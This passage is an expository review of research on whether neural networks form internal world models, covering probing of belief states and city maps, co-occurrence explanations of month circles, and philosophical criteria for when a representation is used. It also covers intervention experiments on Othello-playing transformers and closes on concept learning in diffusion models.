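Language models compute similar beliefs about new processes presented in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models of up to 9 billion parameters sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, linear probes read the beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

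The processes came from four families, including Mess3. In two of the other three, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did, so the probes were reading more than the model's next-letter prediction.

But some of the high scores arise because any network that keeps track of recent letters gives a probe information from which to compute these beliefs. The researchers also gave the models letters drawn independently, with no hidden process behind them, and calculated what an observer who wrongly assumed the process would believe after the last few letters. In three of the four families, probes recovered much of this belief too. For most of the processes, scores were higher on sequences that really came from the process, once the calculation covered enough letters. This difference is better evidence than the scores themselves. Balcells and colleagues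 also changed the beliefs inside the models, and the models' predictions changed accordingly.

### A map from seven geometric tasks

A belief state changes with every letter. Other latent variables are fixed properties of things, such as the location of a city. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied how networks learn such properties from indirect evidence. (Park was also the first author of *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*.)

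The hidden world consisted of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants, on a flat map. Each city had a random number as its name. A program wrote questions about the cities along with the answers, for example that the distance between cities 0865 and 4879 is 769. Small six-layer transformers learned to predict this text character by character, and they never received a coordinate. There were seven kinds of question:

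| Task | Question | How the cities were arranged after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Thread-like strands |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A sheet |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline through several cities? | Often a sheet |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
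| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of several others? | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Do the lines between two pairs of cities cross? | The network failed to learn the task |

The networks performed well on every task except crossing, and linear probes could read the coordinates from their activations. The task answers do not always determine the coordinates completely. Rotating the map leaves all distances the same, and slanting it sideways leaves all triangle areas the same. A linear probe can undo both changes, so this ambiguity does not lower its score.

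The networks differed more than the probe's success suggests. All of them learned about the same cities, but their activations were similar mainly in the directions that the probe selected. Park remarks that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

To compare two networks as a whole, Park calculated how similar each network's activations were for every pair of cities, then measured how well the two sets of similarities agreed. This measure, *centred kernel alignment*, runs from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by rotating the activations or scaling them uniformly. It fell as low as 0.48 between networks trained on different single tasks. Even networks trained on the same task could differ considerably if they started from different random weights.

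Training on more than one task made the networks' representations much more similar. With two or three tasks each, the average similarity was about 0.85 in the later layers, even between networks that had no task in common. Crossing, which no network learned when trained on it alone, became learnable alongside any other task. In a network trained on all seven tasks, plotting the activations along the two directions in which they varied most showed a recognisable world map, without a probe.

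### Adding Atlantis

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on questions about them. The new cities did not change any of the old answers. If the network computes all seven answers from one shared map, learning a city's location from one kind of question should let it answer the other six kinds.

Fine-tuning on angles improved the network's answers to every kind of question about Atlantis, while fine-tuning on distances let it use the new cities only for distances. The distance data was more than enough to locate the new cities. On a flat map, the distances to three known cities that are not in a line determine the location of a fourth, and there were 100,000 examples for 100 cities.

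Distance questions also made other training less effective. Park fine-tuned the network on each of the 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do at least as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance often did worse. Park then fitted a probe to 4,000 of the original cities and applied it to Atlantis. After fine-tuning on angles and compass directions, the probe placed the Atlantis cities roughly where they belonged. After fine-tuning on distances and perimeters, it failed completely. Across all the pairs, the errors were nearly ten times as large when distance was one of the tasks.

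A network that had Atlantis in its training data from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the mid-ocean location was not the problem. Park suggests that training on distances stores new cities in directions of the activations that the other tasks don't use, but has not shown that this is the mechanism. The networks trained only on distance were also the least like the other single-task networks, which is a partial warning sign.

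These networks are small and the problem is artificial, but the result shows a limit of decodable maps in general. A probe fitted to the original cities describes how the network represents places it learned about in training. It does not guarantee that the network will put a new place on the same map, even when the network has enough information to do so. Vafa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when a transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly failed to apply gravity to a new task.

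### Maps and circles from word statistics

Park's networks had to work out locations from geometry. Places and times are easier to learn from ordinary text, because words for nearby places and times tend to appear together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that these co-occurrence patterns are enough to explain several well-known findings: language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve, and linear probes can read the positions of places from their activations.

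Their theory begins with simple word embeddings, which assign one fixed list of numbers to each word, whatever the context. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their individual probabilities. The association between them is approximately

$$M_{ij} = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

which is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that attract each other. Training gives the words vectors whose dot products reproduce these associations as well as possible, so $w_i \cdot w_j \approx M_{ij}$.

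Suppose the months are numbered from 0 to 11 and the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March are then as strongly associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, because shifting both months by the same amount does not change their association. It means that $M_{mn} = C(m - n)$ for some function $C$ that repeats every 12 months and satisfies $C(d) = C(-d)$.

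To find the vectors, one looks for patterns that the table of associations only rescales. A cosine wave that goes through the year $k$ times is such a pattern:

$$\sum_n C(m-n)\cos\frac{\pi k n}{6} = \sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{\pi k (m-d)}{6} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{\pi k m}{6}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{\pi k d}{6}$$

The first step substitutes $d = m - n$. The second expands the cosine of a difference, and the sine terms cancel because $C(d) = C(-d)$. A sine wave works in the same way, with the same $\lambda_k$. If no $\lambda_k$ is negative, the vector for month $m$ is therefore, apart from an entry that is the same for every month,

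$$w_m = \frac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\frac{\pi m}{6},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\frac{\pi m}{6},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\frac{\pi m}{3},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\frac{\pi m}{3},\ \ldots\right)$$

The first two entries put the months on a circle in calendar order, 30 degrees apart. The later entries have smaller amplitudes and oscillate more times over the year. If the association halves with every month of separation, for instance, $\lambda_1$ is about 2 and $\lambda_2$ about 1, so the circle is the most prominent pattern.

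Years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve. For places, the waves run across a map. The slowest waves vary gradually from one end of the range to the other, and the sum of a few of them approximates a straight line, so a linear probe can read off a date or a latitude.

Embeddings trained on Wikipedia matched these predictions well, and so did the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The curve of years departs from the predictions at the two world wars, where it has kinks because so many articles concentrate on a few years that the symmetry breaks down.

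### How much of a language model's map is word association

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied this idea to a prominent claim. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had trained probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2, and described the result as evidence of a basic world model. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to fixed vectors, using Gurnee and Tegmark's own list of names:

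| What the probe reads | $R^2$ for latitude and longitude | Median error for places | $R^2$ for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the GloVe vectors for the words in the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| One fixed vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Activations of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Activations of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

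The vectors in the second row have an advantage because each belongs to a known person or place, while a language model has to work out which one a name refers to. However, they involve no computation on the name. The language models compare better on median error than on $R^2$, since Pythia has half the median error of the fixed vectors with about the same $R^2$.

Much of the probes' accuracy comes from getting the country or century right. Predicting that every place is at the average location for its country would give an $R^2$ of about 0.96. Within countries, even Llama-2's predictions correlated at only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude.

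A linear probe can also score well on countries even if the activations contain no map. With thousands of activations and only a few hundred countries and territories, it can learn a separate location for each one. Barenholtz therefore left out one continent at a time when fitting the probes. Predictions for the omitted continents were worse than guessing the average location for every representation, including Llama-2's. This test is severe, because a probe fitted without the Americas has to extrapolate far beyond its data. But a real map should help with it, and accurate decoding on a random selection of places is much weaker evidence of a map.

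### The latent variable behind the statistics

In the same paper, Karkada and colleagues set every association between two months to zero, as if the months had nothing to do with each other, although they describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. The months still formed a circle in the right order. This result complicates the view that co-occurrence is a rival to the idea that models recover latent variables.

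The circle reappeared because other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". The embeddings had 1,000 numbers per word for a vocabulary of 25,000, so they could store only the strongest patterns in the whole table, including the seasons. The twelve months and ten highly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words such as "seventeen" did not help.

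To explain this, Karkada and colleagues assume that a latent variable $t$, the time of year, influences many words at once. Word $i$ is most common around its own time $t_i$:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big[1 + g(t - t_i)\big],$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and averages out to zero over the year. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over all times of year gives

$$P(i, j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big],$$

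where $K$ depends only on the time between the two words' peaks. Translation symmetry no longer has to be assumed, since it follows from the latent variable. The model also explains the robustness. The strength of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, while the experiment altered only the $12 \times 12$ entries for the months.

The two explanations are compatible. Pairwise statistics are enough to produce the circle, and they have this form because an unobserved variable affects many words together. The vectors recover each month's place in the year, up to a rotation of the circle.

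The circle represents where "December" belongs in the year but doesn't determine the season in which a particular story is set, so it still falls short of inversion. To estimate the season, a model has to combine the evidence from the story's words, as a belief state does.

Simple addition can recover a good deal of information about a latent variable. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors of short stories that conveyed one of twelve emotions without naming it, and identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. The attention weights in Piotrowski and colleagues' networks also add up evidence from separate letters, but count earlier letters less.

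RRXOR is the clearest case that word association cannot explain. Any two of its bits are uncorrelated, so a table of pairwise associations contains only zeros, yet a transformer still learned the beliefs. Park's city map is a less extreme case, because although nearby cities did not appear together more often than distant ones, the answers that usually accompany a city could partly indicate its location. Neither experiment shows how much language models rely on such higher-order structure in ordinary text.

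Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a latent variable with eight states to text that was closer to ordinary writing. While Gemma 2 2B wrote short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations at each token in one of eight unrelated directions, one for each state. The states formed a ring, and the active state persisted with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the finished documents alone.

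A probe on the new transformer identified the active state 58% of the time. An ideal observer who knew the ring and Gemma's exact probabilities would have been right 76% of the time. Another transformer, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven at random, reached 52% on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the traces each state leaves in the text, and only a little from knowing which states follow which.

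The arrangement of the eight states was more revealing. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only the part of each document before the first change of state, so that traces of a neighbouring state alone could not create a ring. With this restriction, the ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation, but a search for circular patterns found one that explained 38% of the variation between the states. The true order fitted best out of all 2,520 ways to order eight states around a ring, whereas it did not fit unusually well in the transformer trained on random jumps.

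This experiment confirms that the shape of a real latent variable can appear in a network's activations. It doesn't favour either explanation of how this happens, because traces of neighbouring states also appeared close together in the training text, as neighbouring months do.

### What agreement between models adds

Different models often arrange their representations of the same things in similar ways, and some researchers take this as further evidence that models are recovering the structure of the world. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, is that capable models grow more alike because they are all approaching the same representation of reality. They suggest that one reason is training on more tasks, since fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few.

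Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer a different explanation. Biologists use the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that matters to an organism and that it can perceive. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red. Bosch and colleagues argue that systems develop similar representations where their data, goals and physical or architectural limits overlap, and different ones where they don't. They see the differences as often being useful adaptations, whereas under the Platonic hypothesis they should mostly be errors that shrink as systems improve. One systematic difference is that many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape.

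Agreement between models rules out that a representation is an accident of a single training run, but it is weaker evidence of where the representation comes from. Simple word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B both arrange the months in a circle, but they learned from text with the same co-occurrence patterns, so their agreement isn't evidence that either contains more than those patterns.

Park's networks are a better test, because networks with no task in common still became similar. The city names were random, so the cities' locations are the most plausible source of the similarity. This supports the idea that training on more tasks narrows the range of representations a network can learn. But the average similarity levelled off at about 0.85 with two and three tasks, and all the networks compared had the same architecture. The networks trained on a single task had also learned about the same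 world, yet the geometry of their representations still depended on the task.

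## When a model counts as using a representation

A probe can find a map of cities in a network's activations whether or not the network's answers depend on that map. Researchers who agree about every measurement can still disagree about whether the model "represents" where cities are, because only some of them require that the answers depend on the map. In *Use and usability*, a review of the concept of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four conditions: an internal state carries information, the information would be useful for the system's goals, the information is in a usable format, and the system uses it.

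### A thermostat

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. In a cold room the strip is straight and closes a switch, which turns the heating on. In a warm room it bends away from the switch and the heating stops. The strip meets all four conditions, but other parts of the device may meet only some of them:

| Part of the thermostat | Carries information about | Useful for heating the room | Usable by a simple switch | Used |
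|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal strip | Temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermometer on the cover, connected to nothing | Temperature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Electrical resistance of the copper wires | Temperature | Yes | No | No |
| Humidity dial on the cover | Humidity | No | Yes | No |

The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, so in principle you could work out the temperature from it, but a simple switch cannot respond to so small a change. The humidity dial is easy to read but irrelevant to the heating. It would become useful if the owner added a dehumidifier, because usefulness always depends on the task. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls matters to a rat only if the rat might climb out.

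Researchers usually count a format in a neural network as usable if a linear probe can read it. This is an assumption about what the later layers can do. The signals leaving the eye contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder cannot extract it until the brain processes them further.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, states the information condition mathematically. The information that an internal state $R$ carries about a feature $z$ is

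$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R),$$

where $H(z)$ is the average surprise at learning the value of $z$, and $H(z \mid R)$ is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows $R$. If the room is warm half the time and cold half the time, $H(z)$ is 1 bit. A strip that is always right carries the whole bit, and one that is right 90% of the time, in warm and cold rooms alike, carries 0.53 bits.

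Any value above zero satisfies the condition, so it excludes very little. The measure is also symmetric, so the room carries as much information about the strip as the strip does about the room, but nobody would say that the room represents the strip. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing the world only meant carrying information about it, language models would face no special barrier to representing the world.

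Measuring information also does not distinguish correct from incorrect behavior. If someone fits the strip backwards, so that the heating comes on in warm rooms, the strip still carries the full bit.

### Representations that can be wrong

Many philosophers therefore require that a representation can be mistaken. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for neural networks: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. A reading lamp next to the thermostat illustrates misrepresentation. The lamp warms the strip, which bends as it would in a warm room. The thermostat then keeps the heating off, which would be right if the room were warm, but the room is getting cold.

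Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) work through the criteria with a small circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The circuit receives two shapes and two faces. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if the shapes match, $B_2$ is 1 if the faces have the same expression, and the answer $C$ is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$, meaning that both pairs match or both differ.

For two diamonds and two smiling faces, all three variables equal 1. If we set $B_2$ to 0 without changing the faces, $C$ becomes 0, which is wrong for these faces but would be right if one of them were frowning. So $B_2$ tracks whether the faces match, the answer depends on it, and giving it a false value produces the expected error.

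Yetman requires that the state play a causal role in robust behaviour related to the feature. Yetman rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, because errors in behaviour can occur without errors in the representation, and vice versa. Someone who aligns a good map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a map that is right only about the highways works perfectly for a driver who never leaves them.

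This is a good reason not to infer a faulty representation from a faulty answer. It is less of a problem for experiments, because a researcher who changes $B_2$ knows which value is false and can check whether the answer changes to match it.

Geiger and colleagues raise a difficulty that experiments do not resolve as easily. If a network gets one particular pair of faces wrong, we can say either that it runs the circuit above and misrepresents that pair, or that it runs a slightly different circuit, with the exception built in, and misrepresents nothing. The second description fits the network better, so preferring the first requires another reason, such as its simplicity or its success in predicting how the network handles new inputs.

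### World models that are more than a consequence of the data

The same problem of excluding trivial cases arises for world models. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) divide a network into a first part $f_1$, which turns the input into activations, and a second part $f_2$, which turns the activations into the output. If a process $G$ turns the state of the world $z$ into the input, the activations contain a world model when

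$$g(f_1(G(z))) = \varphi(z).$$

Here $\varphi(z)$ is a simplified description of the world, such as the positions of the discs on a board, and $g$ is a simple function, such as a linear probe. Without restrictions on $g$ and $\varphi$, the equation would hold for any network.

Even with the limit, the definition requires little more than that the description be decodable. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore add further conditions. They call a world model *learned* only if no comparably simple function can read it from the input. For example, suppose a network receives a planet's last two positions as ordinary numbers. The planet's velocity is proportional to the difference between them, so a linear probe could find it in the raw input, and finding it in the activations is no evidence of learning. For the same reason, they think more work is needed before anyone can call the maps Gurnee and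 Tegmark found in Llama-2 learned, since word co-occurrence already contains so much geographic information.

A world model is *emergent* only if no comparably simple function can read it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must encode their sentiment, so finding it there is unsurprising.

The last condition is that the network uses its world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model *causal* if it determines some varying aspect of the output. Their example is a network from 2017 that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive continuations when researchers held that neuron at 1 and negative ones when they held it at 0. The neuron could not determine the next character by itself, so this world model was causal but incomplete. Li and colleagues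 doubt that anyone will find a complete one in a system like ChatGPT.

### Why a probe cannot show use

Researchers fit a probe to labels they supply, without using the network's output. The probe can therefore read a quantity that the later layers don't use, like the activation $b$ in the denoised circle example, which encoded size but had no effect on the picture. A linear probe can combine thousands of activations, so some combination will often match a simple feature of the world.

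*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares decoding information from a model's activations to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might be able to do it, but that wouldn't mean that the pond represents the word.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that the score also depends on the type of probe and the data used to train it. A powerful probe may itself compute the feature from simpler ones, and a weak probe may miss a feature that the network stores in an unexpected form.

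*Control tasks*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, address the first of these problems. The researcher gives the inputs arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word, and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe predicts these almost as well as the real labels, its success is weak evidence about the network. A related check applies the probe to a network with random weights. Passing these checks suggests that training made the information easier to read, but the unconnected thermometer would pass too. Random networks also preserve much of their input, so the trained network may still use the information even if a probe scores well on a random one.

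### Removing and replacing information

To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the model's activations. The simplest way is *ablation*, which means switching off some neurons and measuring what gets worse. But networks usually spread a concept over many neurons and use the same neurons for several concepts, so ablation tends to damage other concepts along with the target.

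*Iterative nullspace projection* is more selective. The researcher fits a linear probe, takes its direction $w$, scaled to length 1, and removes that direction from the activations $x$:

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

After a researcher removes the direction that a linear probe uses to detect a concept, a new probe may still detect the concept in what remains. The researcher therefore keeps fitting new probes and removing their directions until linear probes fail. If the network then does worse at its task, it probably relied on some of the removed information.

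It can be hard to identify what the model used. In the circle example, nullspace projection removes size from both $a$ and $b$, so it cannot show that only $a$ mattered. It can also remove information about other concepts. If most strawberries are red, removing colour removes some of the evidence about the fruit. The projection may also leave the concept in a nonlinear form that the network still uses.

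*Activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, replaces information instead. Millière and Buckner describe it with two prompts. The researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" but replaces one component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that differs between the prompts and that later layers use. Because the network itself produced the inserted values, the edit is less likely to have simply disrupted the computation. But the result would be the same whether the component carries the country or already carries the answer.

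Researchers often have to search for the right part of a network's activations to replace. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned a task like the one with shapes and faces. No group of its neurons corresponded to $B_1$ or $B_2$, but after rotating the activations, the researchers could find both variables and change them separately. A rotation is a fairly restricted transformation. If any transformation were allowed, the search would prove nothing, because a 2025 theorem shows that, under mild conditions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some transformation makes the network count as implementing the algorithm. A successful replacement is therefore good evidence only if the transformation is simple and still works on inputs not used in the search.

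### Changing one disc on the internal board

The network that learned Othello from lists of moves probably contains the clearest example of a representation that passes these tests. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. They also trained a version without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on the full range of games, including the omitted ones, which it could not have memorised.

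Linear probes used to read the board from the activations got at least 20% of the squares wrong, compared with about 27% in a network with random weights. A two-layer probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% in the random network. Its high error rate in the random network shows that the two-layer probe was not working out the board by itself from traces of the moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues note that whether a square on the board is occupied is a linear function of the input, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Occupancy therefore doesn't count as learned by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The colours of the discs are a better test because they depend on which discs later moves have flipped.

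To test for use, the researchers changed the colour of one disc on the internal board:

1. Run the network on an unfinished game and read the board with the probe.
2. Choose a disc, such as a white one on E6, and adjust the activations in small steps until the probe reads it as black.
3. Let the network complete its computation from the altered activations.
4. Compare its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

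Each adjustment has the form

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x},$$

where $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The adjustments are aimed only at the probe's reading, so nothing in the procedure forces the predicted moves to change correctly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had to edit the fourth layer and every layer after it. When they edited only one layer, the next could restore the original colour.

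If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or about six wrong moves in every hundred cases, since each wrong move counts twice. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach. This is the most impressive result in the paper, because the network cannot have learned which moves usually follow a position that never occurs.

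Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed why the linear probes had failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network predicts moves for both players, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly, compared with 75% for a probe for black and white.

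Let $s$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when $s \times t = 1$. A linear probe can add $s$ and $t$ but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colours even when the activations encode both numbers.

With the right code, the edit became much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer:

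| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Hopkins and colleagues: change a disc's colour, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li, Hopkins and colleagues: change a disc's colour, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |
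| Nanda and colleagues: edit the board in the second half of a game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The network in the last row seems to have another method in the second half of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler clues may be enough to find the legal moves when few empty squares are left. Yet changing the network's representation of the board still changed the moves, so a network can use a representation without relying on it alone.

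### A board that the network does not use

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller Othello networks and found that a probe can decode the board even when the network doesn't use it. They took a position with two possible next moves and ran the network on the game with the second move played. At one layer, they changed the activations so that the probe decoded the board that would have followed the first move. If the network used the board at that layer, its scores for the following move should have become similar to those it gave after the first move.

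In an eight-layer network, this worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although linear probes on those layers classified 99.5% of the squares correctly. Results were similar in a four-layer network with a single attention head.

The result was different for one-layer networks. A linear probe could read the board about as well as in the first layer of the larger networks, where it got roughly 91% of the squares right, but editing the board representation did not change the next-move scores to match. The smallest network still chose legal moves about 95% of the time, so it must have relied mostly on something other than that representation.

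A likely explanation is that the board appears too late in the one-layer network to be of much use. Working out a legal move from the board requires checking whether a line of opposing discs ends in one of the player's own, but little more than the final scoring of moves comes after the activations that the probe reads. Hazineh and colleagues suggest something similar for the last two layers of the larger network, where the board is still readable but the network has already used the board information from the middle layers.

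These tests are less exact than the earlier ones because they compare overall patterns of scores, averaged over 50 games, and don't count wrong moves. Hazineh and colleagues write in one place that shallow networks do not use the board causally, and in another only that they are worse at doing so.

### Used, inert and flexibly usable

The Othello results suggest how to make the definitions precise. A model *uses* a representation in producing a response if changing the representation changes the response in the way we would predict from the representation's content. Baker and colleagues illustrate why an arbitrary effect is not enough. A stroke might disrupt a frog's hunting, whereas stimulating exactly the right neurons could make the frog respond to a worm that isn't there. Only the second effect depends on what the neurons represent.

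A representation is *inert* with respect to a particular response if it can be decoded but plays no causal part in producing that response. The model may still use it to produce a different response, or may come to use it later. Similarly, someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language by its sound can't yet act on its meaning, but may be able to after learning the language.

A representation is *flexibly usable* if the system can use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. The strip in the thermostat is used but not flexibly usable, because it can only open and close one switch. A digital thermostat that stores the temperature as a number can also display it, record it or control a fan with it.

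Yetman thinks that this generality belongs in the definition of representation. On this view, a map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, and Harding's criteria miss this because they apply to one task at a time. But building generality into the definition would hide the difference between using a representation for one task and using it for new ones, which experiments can detect. Editing the internal board shows that a network uses it to choose legal moves, while the inductive bias results of Vafa and colleagues suggest that similar networks generalise poorly from the board when they learn a new task.

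A test for flexible use therefore needs at least two contexts. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces, and who can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child represents sameness in general, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If the method fails, the child represents at most the sameness of faces.

### When an intervention has no effect

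If an edit changes nothing, the researcher may have edited the wrong thing. The Othello network shows why this objection is serious. In 2022, the best available linear probe classified discs as black or white. An edit along its directions might well have failed, and a researcher could have concluded that the network did not use a representation of the board, when it was using one with a slightly different encoding.

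The network may also undo an edit. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers to change the predictions. They suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit, or that the network may compensate for the edit, as other researchers have observed in language models.

Backup copies cause a similar problem. Suppose that two activations, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 for large circles and 0 for small ones, and that the later layers set the radius from $\max(a, b)$. For a large circle, lowering either activation to 0 has no effect because the other is still 1, but lowering both to 0 makes the circle small. If an edit has no effect, that is therefore evidence about the representation the researcher changed, but much weaker evidence that the model ignores the concept.

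Researchers can make such a result more convincing by probing the later layers to check that the edit lasted, simultaneously editing every copy they can find, and showing that the same method works in a comparable case. Someone can still object that the model relies on a representation nobody has found, and the theorem about unrestricted transformations guarantees that a sufficiently complicated one exists. Because this objection is always available, it should count only when it comes with a specific alternative that is simple enough to test, as "mine" and "yours" were.

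By these standards, the failed edits are fairly good evidence that the one-layer Othello networks don't use a representation of the board. The same kind of edit worked in deeper networks, and the architecture would explain why it failed in shallow ones. But a one-layer network could compute a partial version of the board inside its only layer, before the activations that Hazineh and colleagues probed and edited.

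## Concepts a model can produce before prompts elicit them

Researchers edited an Othello network's internal representation of the board and found out what the network relies on when it chooses a legal move. In 2024, Park and colleagues also used edits to make small image generators produce images that the generators did not yet produce on request. They concluded that generative models learn to manipulate concepts before ordinary prompts can elicit the result.

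### An experiment with circles

Park and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles. Each training picture came with numbers for the circle's size and its amounts of red, green and blue. They then prompted the model for small blue circles, which were absent from training. For the main result they used muted colours, with reds centred on (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and blues on (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).

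To follow the model's progress, they use a *concept space*, which has one axis for each concept. Formally, it is the set of all lists of concept values $z$ that the data-generating process can draw. If colour runs from red at 0 to blue at 1, and size from large at 0 to small at 1, the training classes are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and small blue circles are at (1, 1). A separate classifier, which made no mistakes on its own test pictures, estimates the colour and size of each generated circle. The circles generated for a single request therefore trace a path through the space as training continues.

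A *capability* counts regardless of the method used to elicit it, so if editing the model's activations made it produce small blue circles, that would also show that it can alter the colour of small circles.

### Why the model learns some concepts first

Park and colleagues found that the model learned a concept faster if the concept made more difference to the pixels. They call this difference the *concept signal*:

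$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

The signal for concept $i$ measures how much the picture $G(z)$ changes when the concept changes slightly. A data set with bright reds and blues has a stronger colour signal than one with muted reds and blues. When the colours contrasted more, the model needed fewer training steps to get the colour of the unseen circles right 80% of the time. Increasing the difference between the sizes also reduced the number of steps it needed to get size right that often.

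The squared error in the training objective explains this. Suppose a model ignores colour and draws every circle in the average of red and blue. Each pixel of the circle is then off by half the contrast between the two colours. Doubling the contrast quadruples the squared error, so learning about colour reduces the error much more.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, worked out the effect exactly for a much simpler problem without any pictures. A network receives a list of concept values and has to return the same list. The training data form $s$ clusters, one per concept. The cluster for concept $k$ lies at distance $\mu_k$ along its own axis and has spread $\sigma_k$, and $\mu_k$ plays the part of the concept signal. The test input combines all the cluster centres, as a small blue circle combines "small" and "blue".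 For a network with one linear layer and very small starting weights, the output for concept $k$ after training time $t$ is approximately

$$\mu_k\left(1 - e^{-a_k t}\right), \qquad a_k = \sigma_k^2 + \frac{\mu_k^2}{s}.$$

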